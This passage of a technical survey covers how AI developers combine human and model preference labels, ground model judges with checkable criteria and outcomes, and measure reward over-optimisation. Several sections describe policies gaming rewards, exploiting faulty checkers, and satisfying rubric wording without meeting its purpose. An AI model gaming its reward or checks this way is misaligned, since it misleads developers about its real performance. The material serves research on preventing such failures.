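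No people took part in the main experiments. The oracle was GPT-5 given the correct answers, and GPT-5 without them did about as well. So the results show that a small model and a much stronger one can divide the labelling of problems that have a definite answer. The measure of consistency relies on extracting and counting final answers, so it can't be applied to writing that has none, such as a condolence letter.

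### Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels that guide model labels

To build Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that did well in the bias tests described earlier, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets and used a small amount of human labelling to decide which to trust.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Models wrote notes on each pair, describing the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators used the notes to label a gold set. They could consult search engines and other models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Model judges labelled a larger "silver" set.

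In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to the gold pairs, retrieving more where the reward model did worse. If it gave the correct answer a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 brought in four pairs and a probability of 0.95 brought in one. Several model judges then voted on the label for each new pair after being shown similar examples from the gold set.

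The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the model judges. This left 26 million pairs. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92% of those they reversed.

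Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months. At their reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, they would have labelled roughly 100,000 pairs, or 0.4% of the final dataset, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on that dataset averaged about 86 across seven benchmarks, compared with 74 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

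Human guidance accounted for much of the gain. In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with model judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. After eight rounds, the version without human guidance scored 74.2 and the version with it scored 79.0. Reversing the labels of pairs that failed the filter, instead of discarding the pairs, raised the guided version's score to 83.0 but the other's to only 74.5.

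The benefit of human ratings depended on how the annotators worked, however. When they chose quickly, seeing only the conversation and the two responses, their labels were little better than a model's and raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw the models' notes, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and other models as well.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also relabelled the gold set in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

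| Who labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures probably overstate how well the combined methods work, because the annotators used model tools to make the gold labels. The subjective column also leaves out the hardest cases, because annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair they couldn't decide. For example, a pair of condolence letters that careful readers disagree about might never have reached the gold set.

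Stronger judges may also need less human guidance. When all the labelling models voted as a single judge, they averaged 86.0 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The combined judge did better on tests of correctness but slightly worse on a test of real human preferences (75.7 against 77.3), which suggests having people rate more of the questions of taste.

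### Fewer labels from better-qualified raters

Developers can sometimes replace many crowd ratings with a few hundred from experts, as Google reported doing in 2025 for a classifier of unsafe advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the method. A model first labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then finds where examples labelled safe overlap with those labelled unsafe, and experts label only these confusing cases. The model trains on the experts' labels, and the cycle repeats until its agreement with them stops improving.

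Google measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 5% of advertisements as unsafe. They would agree on 90.5% of them by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47.

For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels, and agreement with the experts improved by 55% to 65%. That is 220 to 400 times fewer labels, far short of the 10,000-fold reduction in the headline. The experts were better raters and also saw better-chosen examples, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Small datasets also help when safety policies change and developers have to collect new labels and retrain, according to thenote.app's summary of the same work.

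A company can define what its advertising policy means and appoint experts in it, but nobody has that authority over how to console a stranger. This method therefore works better for applying an agreed rule than for finding out what people value.

### Asking for a score or a preference

The form of the question also affects the cost. Suppose two models have already scored the politeness of a set of emails from 1 to 5. A person can give each email a careful score or just say which model's score is closer. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a budget between these two questions when the goal is to estimate a quantity such as average politeness.

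Asking a person which model's score is closer costs less than asking for a score, but the answer leaves out a lot. If the models give an email 3 and 4, and the person says that 4 is closer, the true score could be anything from 3.5 to 5. Dong and colleagues show that some true scores are therefore essential, because an estimate from preferences alone can stay wrong however many people answer. Preferences are worth adding when they provide enough information to justify their cost.

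Suppose a true score costs ρ times as much as a preference, and knowing the preference removes a fraction r² of the variance left after using the models' scores. By a standard sampling calculation for a simple average, preferences are worth buying if r² is greater than 1/ρ. With ρ = 20 and r² = 0.5, a budget that would buy 100 true scores could instead buy 86 true scores and 280 preferences, which together give the same precision as 139 true scores. If r² were still 0.5 but a true score cost only 1.5 times as much as a preference, the developer should buy only true scores.

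In a study of how hedging words relate to politeness in online requests, Dong and colleagues found that their method gave more precise estimates than simpler ways of spending the budget. But they derived the preferences from existing human scores, so nobody answered the cheaper question of which score is closer. People might misjudge this, which would lower r².

### Which people to ask

So far, "person" has meant anyone who can give a better label than a model. When people disagree because they value different things, the choice of person can determine what the policy learns.

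Filtering out low-quality raters can accidentally remove careful raters with minority views. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that tiredness and lack of expertise lower the quality of preference labels, but that there is usually no true label to check a rater against. A developer who drops raters for often disagreeing with the majority will lose these careful raters along with the careless ones. Giving each rater some comparisons twice can help tell the two groups apart, since careless raters will contradict themselves more often.

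Choosing the most informative comparisons for people to rate can also help some people less than others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had a model predict people's preferences from written profiles, then replaced a fifth of the predictions with the people's own labels. Replacing the predictions that the model was least sure of raised the average quality of the labels by 1.1 to 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with replacing predictions at random. For the worst-predicted tenth of people, the change ranged from a loss of 0.04 points to a gain of 0.6.

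Their alternative, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), takes into account who benefits from each label. It gives each person a utility U, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of the training labels that represent that person. A comparison that the person has labelled counts as having no error. The value of asking for one more label is roughly

error removed × priority of the person × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

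Here ρ sets how strongly to favour people whose preferences the labels represent badly (it is unrelated to the price ratio above). At ρ = 1 the last factor is always 1, so only the error and the priority count. At ρ = −5, the researchers' main setting, the factor shrinks quickly as U rises.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of readers disagree about condolence letters, and each group has 100 comparisons. For readers who want comfort, the model predicts half the comparisons perfectly. On each of the others, it assigns a 63% probability to the wrong letter, for a squared error of 0.40. For readers who want candour, it assigns a 59% probability to the wrong letter in every comparison, for a squared error of 0.35 each time. The developer can afford 50 human labels and treats the groups as equally important.

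| Rule | Labels from comfort readers | Labels from candour readers | U, comfort | U, candour | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Highest average (ρ = 1) | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| WAPA (ρ = −5) | 7 | 43 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.814 |

Maximising the average allocates every label to the group that the model already represented better, because the remaining errors for that group are slightly larger. WAPA lowers average utility by about one point but raises utility for the candour readers by 15 points.

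A developer doesn't know the main model's errors before asking a person, so WAPA estimates them from three other models. If the main model gives letter A a 90% chance and the other models average 30%, the estimated squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If the others also average 90%, the estimate is 0.09, so WAPA misses errors that all the models share. With perfect knowledge of the errors, average utility in the experiments would have been about 96 or 97 points, compared with 90 for WAPA and 85 for random choice.

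Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on four collections of fictional individuals, whose "human" labels were synthetic. Using these labels for 20% of comparisons, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the average gain from using them for every comparison. BAL-PM, a method by Melo and colleagues that favours unfamiliar prompts, recovered 50% to 59%. The two methods differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 points in absolute terms. In a small test, 13 real raters ranked responses by how well they suited the fictional individuals, and WAPA's average rank was close to that of the policy trained entirely on the individuals' labels.

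The priorities clearly affected who got labels. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the individuals, with ρ = 1, gave them more than a third of the budget and raised their label quality by 9 to 10 points. The priorities affected the trained policies much less. In the two collections where the researchers varied the settings, each measure of how well the policy predicted preferences changed by at most 0.13 points. Labels that represent a group better may do little for that group if the policy mostly learns what all the groups have in common.

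Training can lose the disagreement between groups even when every group provides good labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed in early experiments that reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to learn accidental features such as text format. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several reward functions instead of one. They weight the functions so that, for each pair of answers, the total weight of those that rank an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. For a pair that splits raters 73 to 27, two functions with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 would match exactly, while a single function can only rank one answer above the other. They prove that about 1/ε functions are enough to keep the average squared error below ε. Developers can then train a separate policy on each function, and users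 can choose among the policies or see answers from several.

Halpern and colleagues' method works without a record of who gave which rating, but it can't recover the actual groups of raters. Suppose half the raters prefer comfort to candour, and half prefer short letters to long ones. Those totals are the same whether everyone who wants comfort also wants brevity or the two preferences are unrelated, and the method is meant only to match the totals. A developer has to record who gave each rating to find out which people a policy serves badly and ask them for more ratings.

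## Anchoring subjective judgements to objective signals

Developers can also improve a model judge without collecting more human ratings by grounding it, which means training or checking its judgements against verifiable signals such as passed tests and known answers. Grounding takes three forms. Developers can train the judge on tasks with known answers, in the hope that it will also judge better on tasks without them. They can split a judgement into separate criteria and have a program check some of them. Or they can wait for a later outcome, such as a paper's citations or the resolution of a forecast, and score the judgement against it.

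Suppose a model drafts a letter from a tenant asking a landlord to repair a boiler. Training a judge on algebra and programming might help it compare two drafts more carefully. A program can check that a draft has fewer than 150 words and gives the date the boiler failed, while the judge assesses the tone. If the tenant sends one of the drafts, somebody can record whether the landlord repaired the boiler that week. Only this outcome reflects the whole letter, but it is a noisy signal because the landlord might have called an engineer anyway.

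### Training the judge on tasks with known answers

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes training a judge this way. K2 is both the policy and the judge, which the report calls the critic. Before reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tune K2 on public and in-house preference data to give it an initial ability to judge.

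During reinforcement learning, checkers then provide most of the rewards for mathematics, logic puzzles, programming and instructions with measurable requirements. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several responses and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs. The training algorithm rewards a response for scoring above the average of the other responses to the same prompt, so the critic only has to judge their relative quality.

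The critic compares responses using three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics state the values the developers want the assistant to have, and prescriptive rubrics are meant to block known ways of gaming the reward. Human annotators write the third set for particular kinds of request. The developers can make some criteria mandatory, but K2 weighs the rest against its own "internal priors".

The grounding step connects the two kinds of task by training the critic on the policy's latest attempts at the checkable tasks. The critic therefore keeps changing along with the policy as the policy trains. The report describes this update only in general terms, but it could be done by pairing correct attempts with incorrect ones. If 3 of 8 attempts at a problem pass, the checker supplies the right verdict for 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. If 4 pass, there are 16 pairs, and if none or all pass, there are no pairs, so problems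 of middling difficulty would provide the most pairs. K2's developers already select such problems for mathematics and logic, because very easy and very hard ones teach the policy little.

K2 writes well by the usual measures. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark scored by a model judge, its win rate was 85.0%, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3. In July 2025 it ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous responses. But the evaluations don't include a version of K2 whose critic learned from preference data alone, so they don't measure how much the grounding step contributed.

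The step both gives the critic examples with known answers and keeps retraining it as the policy changes. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that retraining can help even without known answers. Their critic writes advice on a draft, and another model, the actor, revises the draft. A judge then scores whether the advice identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it and whether that aspect of the draft improved.

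An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on these scores was more useful than a 120-billion-parameter critic that was not. Alternately retraining the critic and the actor worked better than keeping the critic fixed, and raised Qwen 3 8B's WritingBench score from 72.3 to 76.7. K2's critic could have improved for the same reason, even if it learned nothing about prose from solving equations.

In the JudgeBiasBench tests described earlier, the released K2 model resisted longer wrong answers almost as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but changing the order of the answers overturned far more of its correct verdicts. Training on checkable pairs should help reduce this position bias, because a correct solution is correct in either position. Either K2's training didn't use them for that, or the benefit didn't carry over to ordinary questions.

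### Checking some criteria by program

Many tasks are partly checkable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) divide the assessment of a response into criteria and decide whether a program or a judge should score each one. They developed the method for questions about images.

Suppose the tenant uploads a photograph of an engineer's report and asks for a letter to the landlord. The table shows a possible rubric, with scores for two drafts.

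| Criterion | Importance | Weight | Scored by | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date the boiler failed | Essential | 0.4 | Program | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes the fault code | Additional | 0.2 | Program | 0 | 1 |
| Explains what the fault means for the tenant | Additional | 0.2 | Judge | 0.5 | 1 |
| Is firm but courteous | Additional | 0.2 | Judge | 1 | 1 |

The weighted totals are 0.7 for draft A and 0.6 for draft B. But B gives the wrong date, and a response that fails an essential criterion gets a reward of 0, so good style can't make up for the mistake. A response also gets 0 if it earns only partial credit on two or more essential criteria.

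To check the date, a language model copies it from the draft and a program compares it with the correct date. The model is not given the correct date, because it might copy that instead of looking for a date in the draft. Neither the model nor the judge is given the photograph. A judge that could read the fault code in it might credit the draft with a code it never mentions.

Yu and colleagues also insist that the program check a value taken from the response, not a verdict from the model. If a developer asked a model whether the letter is courteous and had a program confirm that the answer was "yes", the model's judgement would still decide the reward, even though it would look verifiable.

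Some program scores are too close together to be useful. A measure of text similarity may score two transcriptions above 0.9 even though one has a single error and the other has ten. The method therefore stretches the scores within each group of responses. If three responses score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, all above the pass mark, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If every response is below the pass mark, no stretched score can exceed 0.5, so the best response in a bad group does not get full credit.

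The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that reads images and text, on each of three datasets, once with ordinary verifiable rewards and once with rubrics. The average score over 15 benchmarks was higher with rubrics for all three datasets (77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4). The gains are modest, and most of the benchmarks consist of questions about mathematics, charts and documents that have right answers. The results are evidence that finer checking helps with such questions, but not that it helps with more subjective tasks, such as writing a considerate letter.

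The judge scored 95.0% of criteria correctly on held-out data, where the reference was the median score from several stronger models. On matters like courtesy, this figure therefore measures agreement with other models.

Criteria can also come from people's comments. Nvidia's reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), from 2025, extracts yes-or-no principles from written feedback and trains a reward model to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. If a rater wrote that draft A sounded rude, the label would be "courteous: no". This label is more informative than a bare preference for draft B because it records the reason, but it is still one person's opinion, even though it looks like a test result.

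Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, apply a similar division to writing and decision support. Before the policy has written anything, GPT-5 turns each prompt into a weighted rubric, and a smaller model writes code to check explicit requirements such as length, format and forbidden words. Every response to a prompt faces the same criteria, and the judge cannot adjust them to suit a response it has just read. The reward is

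R = (rubric score + share of code checks passed + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

where the overall score is the judge's rating of the whole response and α sets its weight. If a letter scores 0.75 on the rubric, passes one of two code checks and gets 8 out of 10 overall, then at α = 1 the reward is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, or 0.68. The overall score is there because a letter can satisfy every criterion separately and still read badly as a whole.

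With this reward, the judge Qwen 3.5 35B's score for ranking responses on RewardBench 2 rose from 80.0 to 85.1. The judge gained 9.2 points on precise instructions, many of which code can check, but 1.7 points on safety, where it already did well. The researchers also used the reward to train four policies, whose average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. On a creative-writing benchmark, Qwen 3 4B's score rose from 59.4 to 79.8. A model judge scores that benchmark, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences that model judges share.

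A program can check whether a response meets a word limit, but in this method GPT-5 sets the criteria for each prompt, including whether brevity matters and how much it should count against warmth. Automated checks make the scoring more reliable, but they don't make the choice of criteria more objective. A policy can also learn to satisfy a rubric's wording without fulfilling its purpose.

### Scoring judgements against later outcomes

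An outcome can ground a judgement that no program can check. Suppose a judge gives a 70% probability that research proposal A will lead to a more cited paper than proposal B. Once the citations are known, the developer charges the judge the square of its error, which is 0.3² = 0.09 if A wins and 0.7² = 0.49 if B wins. If A's true chance is q and the judge's stated probability is p, the expected penalty is

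q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. The judge therefore gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Forecasting tournaments use the same penalty, called the Brier score.

Developers can use the citations that published papers have already received instead of waiting for new ones. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a judge on pairs of papers from the same field and period, treating the more cited paper as the better one. Without that matching, a judge could do well just by preferring older papers and popular fields.

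*TastyBench* tested existing models on a similar task. It defined research taste partly as the ability to choose good projects, and measured a project's success by how quickly the resulting paper collected citations. Given summaries of two papers, leading models were poor at predicting which would collect citations faster. But the researchers suspect that citation speed is a flawed proxy for research value, so a model might have excellent taste and still do badly on this test.

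Outcomes also exist only for work that somebody has done. If researchers pursue 20 of 100 proposals, a judge can't be trained on outcomes for the other 80. If researchers have always dismissed a promising kind of project, there will be no outcomes to show that they were wrong.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence on how much good work this leaves out. It compared proposals written by models with the research that people went on to pursue. Reviewers gave the lowest chances of success to proposals with no counterpart in the human research, which suggests that most of these were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. However, the reviewers were only predicting success, and individual reviews could be very wrong. In one comparison, a 2026 paper written by people scored 0 for soundness, ranked below two proposals written by models, and was mistaken for a model's work.

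Experiments can provide outcomes much faster than citations do, but this only works when people agree on what to measure. A grieving friend's reply to a condolence letter is also an outcome, but a polite reply is poor evidence that the letter helped.

### The argument that good judgement transfers

Outcomes and program checks cover only some of the judgements that training needs, so a key question is whether grounding also improves the others. *Kimi K2* states that gains on verifiable tasks improve the critic's judgement on complex tasks that lack an explicit reward signal. This argument assumes that verifiable tasks teach careful judging, that this skill carries over to tasks without right answers, and that any remaining errors come from a lack of skill rather than from different values.

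Known answers alone may not teach a judge to reason carefully. When a judge compares two responses, a guess is right half the time, whereas a guess at the answer to a mathematics problem is almost always wrong. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 60% of pairs, and always gets those right, but guesses on the other 40%. It will be right about 80% of the time, and a quarter of its rewarded verdicts will be guesses, so training will also reinforce whatever reasoning preceded those guesses.

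Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this problem by scoring the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. They used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with critiques written by people. From those critiques, a second model learned to list the points that a sound assessment of a pair should cover. It then scored the judge's reasoning by

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the judge got right, u the number it left out and e the number it got wrong. If the judge gets three points right, leaves out one and gets one wrong, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The score raises the reward only when the verdict is also correct, so that a judge cannot earn credit for plausible reasoning that leads to the wrong choice.

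Judges trained this way did better on all seven benchmarks, including two for writing, than judges rewarded only for correct verdicts. Most of the labels were preferences rather than test results, but guessing poses the same problem with both. The study suggests that a modest number of human critiques can teach a judge something it doesn't learn from right-or-wrong feedback.

### Judges that answer first

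A model that can solve a problem may still fail to notice a wrong solution. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen 3 4B answer school mathematics problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, so only 21% of its answers were right. The same model then judged the answers without access to the correct ones. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers, and 91% after one round of training on its own verdicts. Yet it got 93% of the problems right when it solved them without being shown an answer.

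Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful helped only a little. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, which it could still see. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%. Llama 3.1 8B improved similarly, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to answer first.

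If a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It should therefore accept wrong answers no more often than it makes mistakes, which is about 7% of the time here. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers, about ten times that rate, so its supposedly recomputed solutions must have depended on the answer it was shown.

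Adding more judges helped much less. A panel of judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Having the judge answer without seeing the proposed answer also worked as a training reward. Across three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the reward from favouring convincing mistakes, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

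These methods work only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 candidate programs, then compared how often they approved their choice with how often it passed the tests. Writing their own program first narrowed this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

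The remedy also works only when there is a right answer. If the judge and the policy get different answers to a sum, at least one of them is wrong. But two good letters to a landlord may have hardly a sentence in common, so if the judge wrote its own letter first, a difference between the two wouldn't show whether the policy's letter was better or worse. Scoring letters by their similarity to the judge's would just reward the policy for imitating the judge.

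Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could instead commit in advance to a rubric or to tests that a program can run, but leaves this to future work. The rubrics of Weng and colleagues partly fit this description because they exist before the response. But the judge still reads the response when deciding whether it satisfies each criterion, and for a criterion like courtesy, the judge has no answer of its own to compare with the response.

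### A test on research proposals

Developers have trained the newest models heavily on mathematics and programming, where tasks have right answers. If careful judging carries over from such tasks, these models should also be good judges of research. TASTE, the benchmark by Baig and colleagues, tests this on AI safety research. Its 92 pairs of research proposals come from the paired discussions described earlier. A pair qualified only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

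A model passes a pair if it picks the proposal the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, passing 60% of pairs. The other 18 models all scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results. Researchers who took no part in the original discussion agreed with the preferred choice on an estimated 77% of pairs.

The sample is small. The standard error of a 60% score on 92 pairs is

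√(0.60 × 0.40/92) ≈ 0.051

so the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. The human figure rests on 85 pairs and has an interval of about 68% to 86%. Both intervals should really be wider, because the 92 pairs are drawn from only 50 proposals and one proposal can appear in as many as ten pairs.

Picking the best of 19 scores also tends to overstate that model's ability. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would score almost 60% on average. There is some sign that Fable 5 was not guessing, since its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. It rose by the same amount when the model scored each proposal separately. However, these results come from the same set of pairs, so they are not independent evidence.

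Newer models did no better than older ones. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, among the latest that Baig and colleagues tested, both scored close to chance. *IdeaTaste* similarly found that neither using newer models nor giving them more background material brought their research proposals closer to what researchers chose to work on.

A commenter on the forum post by Baig and colleagues objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Unlike the models, the people could at least discuss the proposals and change their minds. This could explain part of the gap between them, but not why nearly all the models performed close to chance.

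These results count against the idea that training on verifiable tasks automatically produces good judgement elsewhere. They don't rule out a smaller benefit, because TASTE covers one specialised kind of judgement and nobody compared the same model with and without a grounded critic's training. That comparison would test the transfer argument directly, but *Kimi K2* doesn't include it either.

### Skill or values

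A judge might disagree with experts because it lacks their skill or because it gives weight to different things. Two equally skilled judges might both see that proposal A is more original and proposal B is more likely to work, yet choose differently. No amount of practice on mathematics would make them agree, for the same reason that a million pairs from mathematics and programming could not distinguish comfort from candour in the earlier example.

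Some of the models' errors on TASTE look like failures of skill. People's values don't depend on which of two proposals comes first, but reversing the order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score worst.

Another error looks more like a difference in priorities. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and the instructions told both raters and models not to focus on how well it did so. The models gave the question a lot of weight anyway. It appeared to drive 42% of their predictions when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, against 5% when they answered different ones. Hiding the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three verdicts.

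Grounding may even contribute to this error. Developers reward models for doing exactly what a prompt asks, because a program can often check this. A judge trained this way could well come to treat a direct answer as a sign of good research. Baig and colleagues did not test what caused the tendency, so this is only a plausible explanation.

*IdeaTaste* argues that models lack research taste, rather than merely having different preferences, on the grounds that reviewers rated the unusual proposals as weaker. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because if the reviewers share the outlook of the researchers whose choices set the standard, they will mark down a proposal for reflecting different priorities as well as for being bad.

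One way to separate the two explanations is to tell a judge what the experts care about and see whether it then agrees with them. Baig and colleagues did something close to this with five models. Adding the researchers' written rubric raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, but made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Adding examples of researchers' preferences as well raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% and lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Models that saw the examples often took shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a researcher tended to like. The rubric's effect suggests that some judges were missing the experts' priorities. But even with the rubric, all five scored well below the researchers' 77%, so a lack of skill probably explains much of the remaining gap.

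## How optimising a proxy departs from the target

Over-optimisation is further training that raises the proxy score while the target score falls. Suppose a reward model overrates effusive sympathy. As training raises the scores it gives, condolence letters may first become warmer, which readers appreciate, and then gushing, which readers dislike.

Noisy labels cause a milder problem. If raters sometimes click the wrong button, the proxy becomes less precise, but training on it can still improve the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a simple case where the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, with the target and the noise both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the target, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average on the target. The target improves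 less than the proxy, but a higher proxy score still means a higher target score on average.

A policy exploits a faulty checker when it gets credit through a flaw in the checker, such as a missing test case or a judge that marks wrong answers as correct because they are neatly formatted. This often leads to over-optimisation, but the target score can stay level rather than fall while the policy collects undeserved credit.

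Value drift occurs when a model's dispositions move away from the target and the change also shows outside its training tasks. A policy that writes gushing letters but otherwise behaves as before has over-optimised without drifting. Good training scores don't rule out damage elsewhere. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports that some policies had high win rates even though their general ability fell.

### When a small step on the proxy helps

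Ye and Benton derived a condition for when training on a proxy improves the target. A response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the policy's responses to the same prompt. A small training step changes the probability of each response y by roughly

Δπ(y) ≈ η · π(y) · A_proxy(y)

where η is the size of the step. To get the change in the average target score, multiply each Δπ(y) by the response's target score and add up the results. The proxy advantages average zero, so subtracting the average target score from every response leaves the sum unchanged. This gives

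change in target ≈ η · average of (A_proxy · A_target) = η · ρ · σ_proxy · σ_target

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of advantages and each σ is a standard deviation. The target therefore improves if ρ is positive on the responses that the policy currently writes. The proxy doesn't have to be very good. With ρ = 0.3, the target improves 30% as fast as it would under a perfect proxy whose scores were equally spread out.

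The derivation assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. In a real network, an update that makes one letter more likely also affects the probability of every similar letter. Ye and Benton saw the target score fall in some runs, sometimes while the correlation was still positive. They also needed about a thousand expert-scored samples to measure the correlation clearly.

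### Why the correlation falls

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of condolence letter. The target reward is 0 for curt letters, 1 for thoughtful ones and −1 for gushing ones. The proxy reward is the same for the first two but 2 for gushing letters. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty, calculated with the earlier formula, where a lower τ means a weaker penalty.

| τ | Curt | Thoughtful | Gushing | Average proxy reward | Average target reward | Correlation |
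|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 72% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| 0.33 | 5% | 63% | 32% | 1.28 | 0.30 | −0.81 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 41% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.16 | −0.95 |

The proxy is the same in every row, but the correlation changes because training changes the mix of letters. At the start, gushing letters are so rare that the proxy's error on them hardly matters, and the correlation mostly reflects the difference between curt and thoughtful letters. Training then removes the curt letters, leaving mostly thoughtful and gushing ones, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The target reward peaks at about 0.61, near τ = 0.64, where the correlation passes through zero.

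*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a similar calculation with five possible outputs. The true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as optimisation gets stronger, then falls to 0.40.

The correlation between the proxy and the target can also fall when the proxy's errors are random. If the target scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71. Once training has removed the obviously bad responses, the target scores of the rest may have a standard deviation of only 0.5, which lowers the correlation to 0.45. This drop slows improvement on the target but can't reverse it.

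A reward model also makes larger errors on text unlike its training pairs. Gao and colleagues gave the example of a reward model that is trained on answers where longer is always better and keeps rewarding extra length after it stops helping. They expected errors of this kind to be the main reason the target score eventually falls.

### The curve of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more ratings than people can easily supply, so Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

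For reinforcement learning, the gain in target reward followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope a − b − b · log d to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the gain there is about 1.8. The gain is gone when log d = a/b, which is at d = e^2.5, or about 12.2. Beyond that point the policy is worse than the model it started from.

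The curve is fairly flat around its peak. Stopping at d = 3 gives a gain of 1.68, or 94% of the maximum, with a KL divergence of 9 instead of 20. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping early.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *b* but almost the same *a*. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from *d* = 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the gain from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

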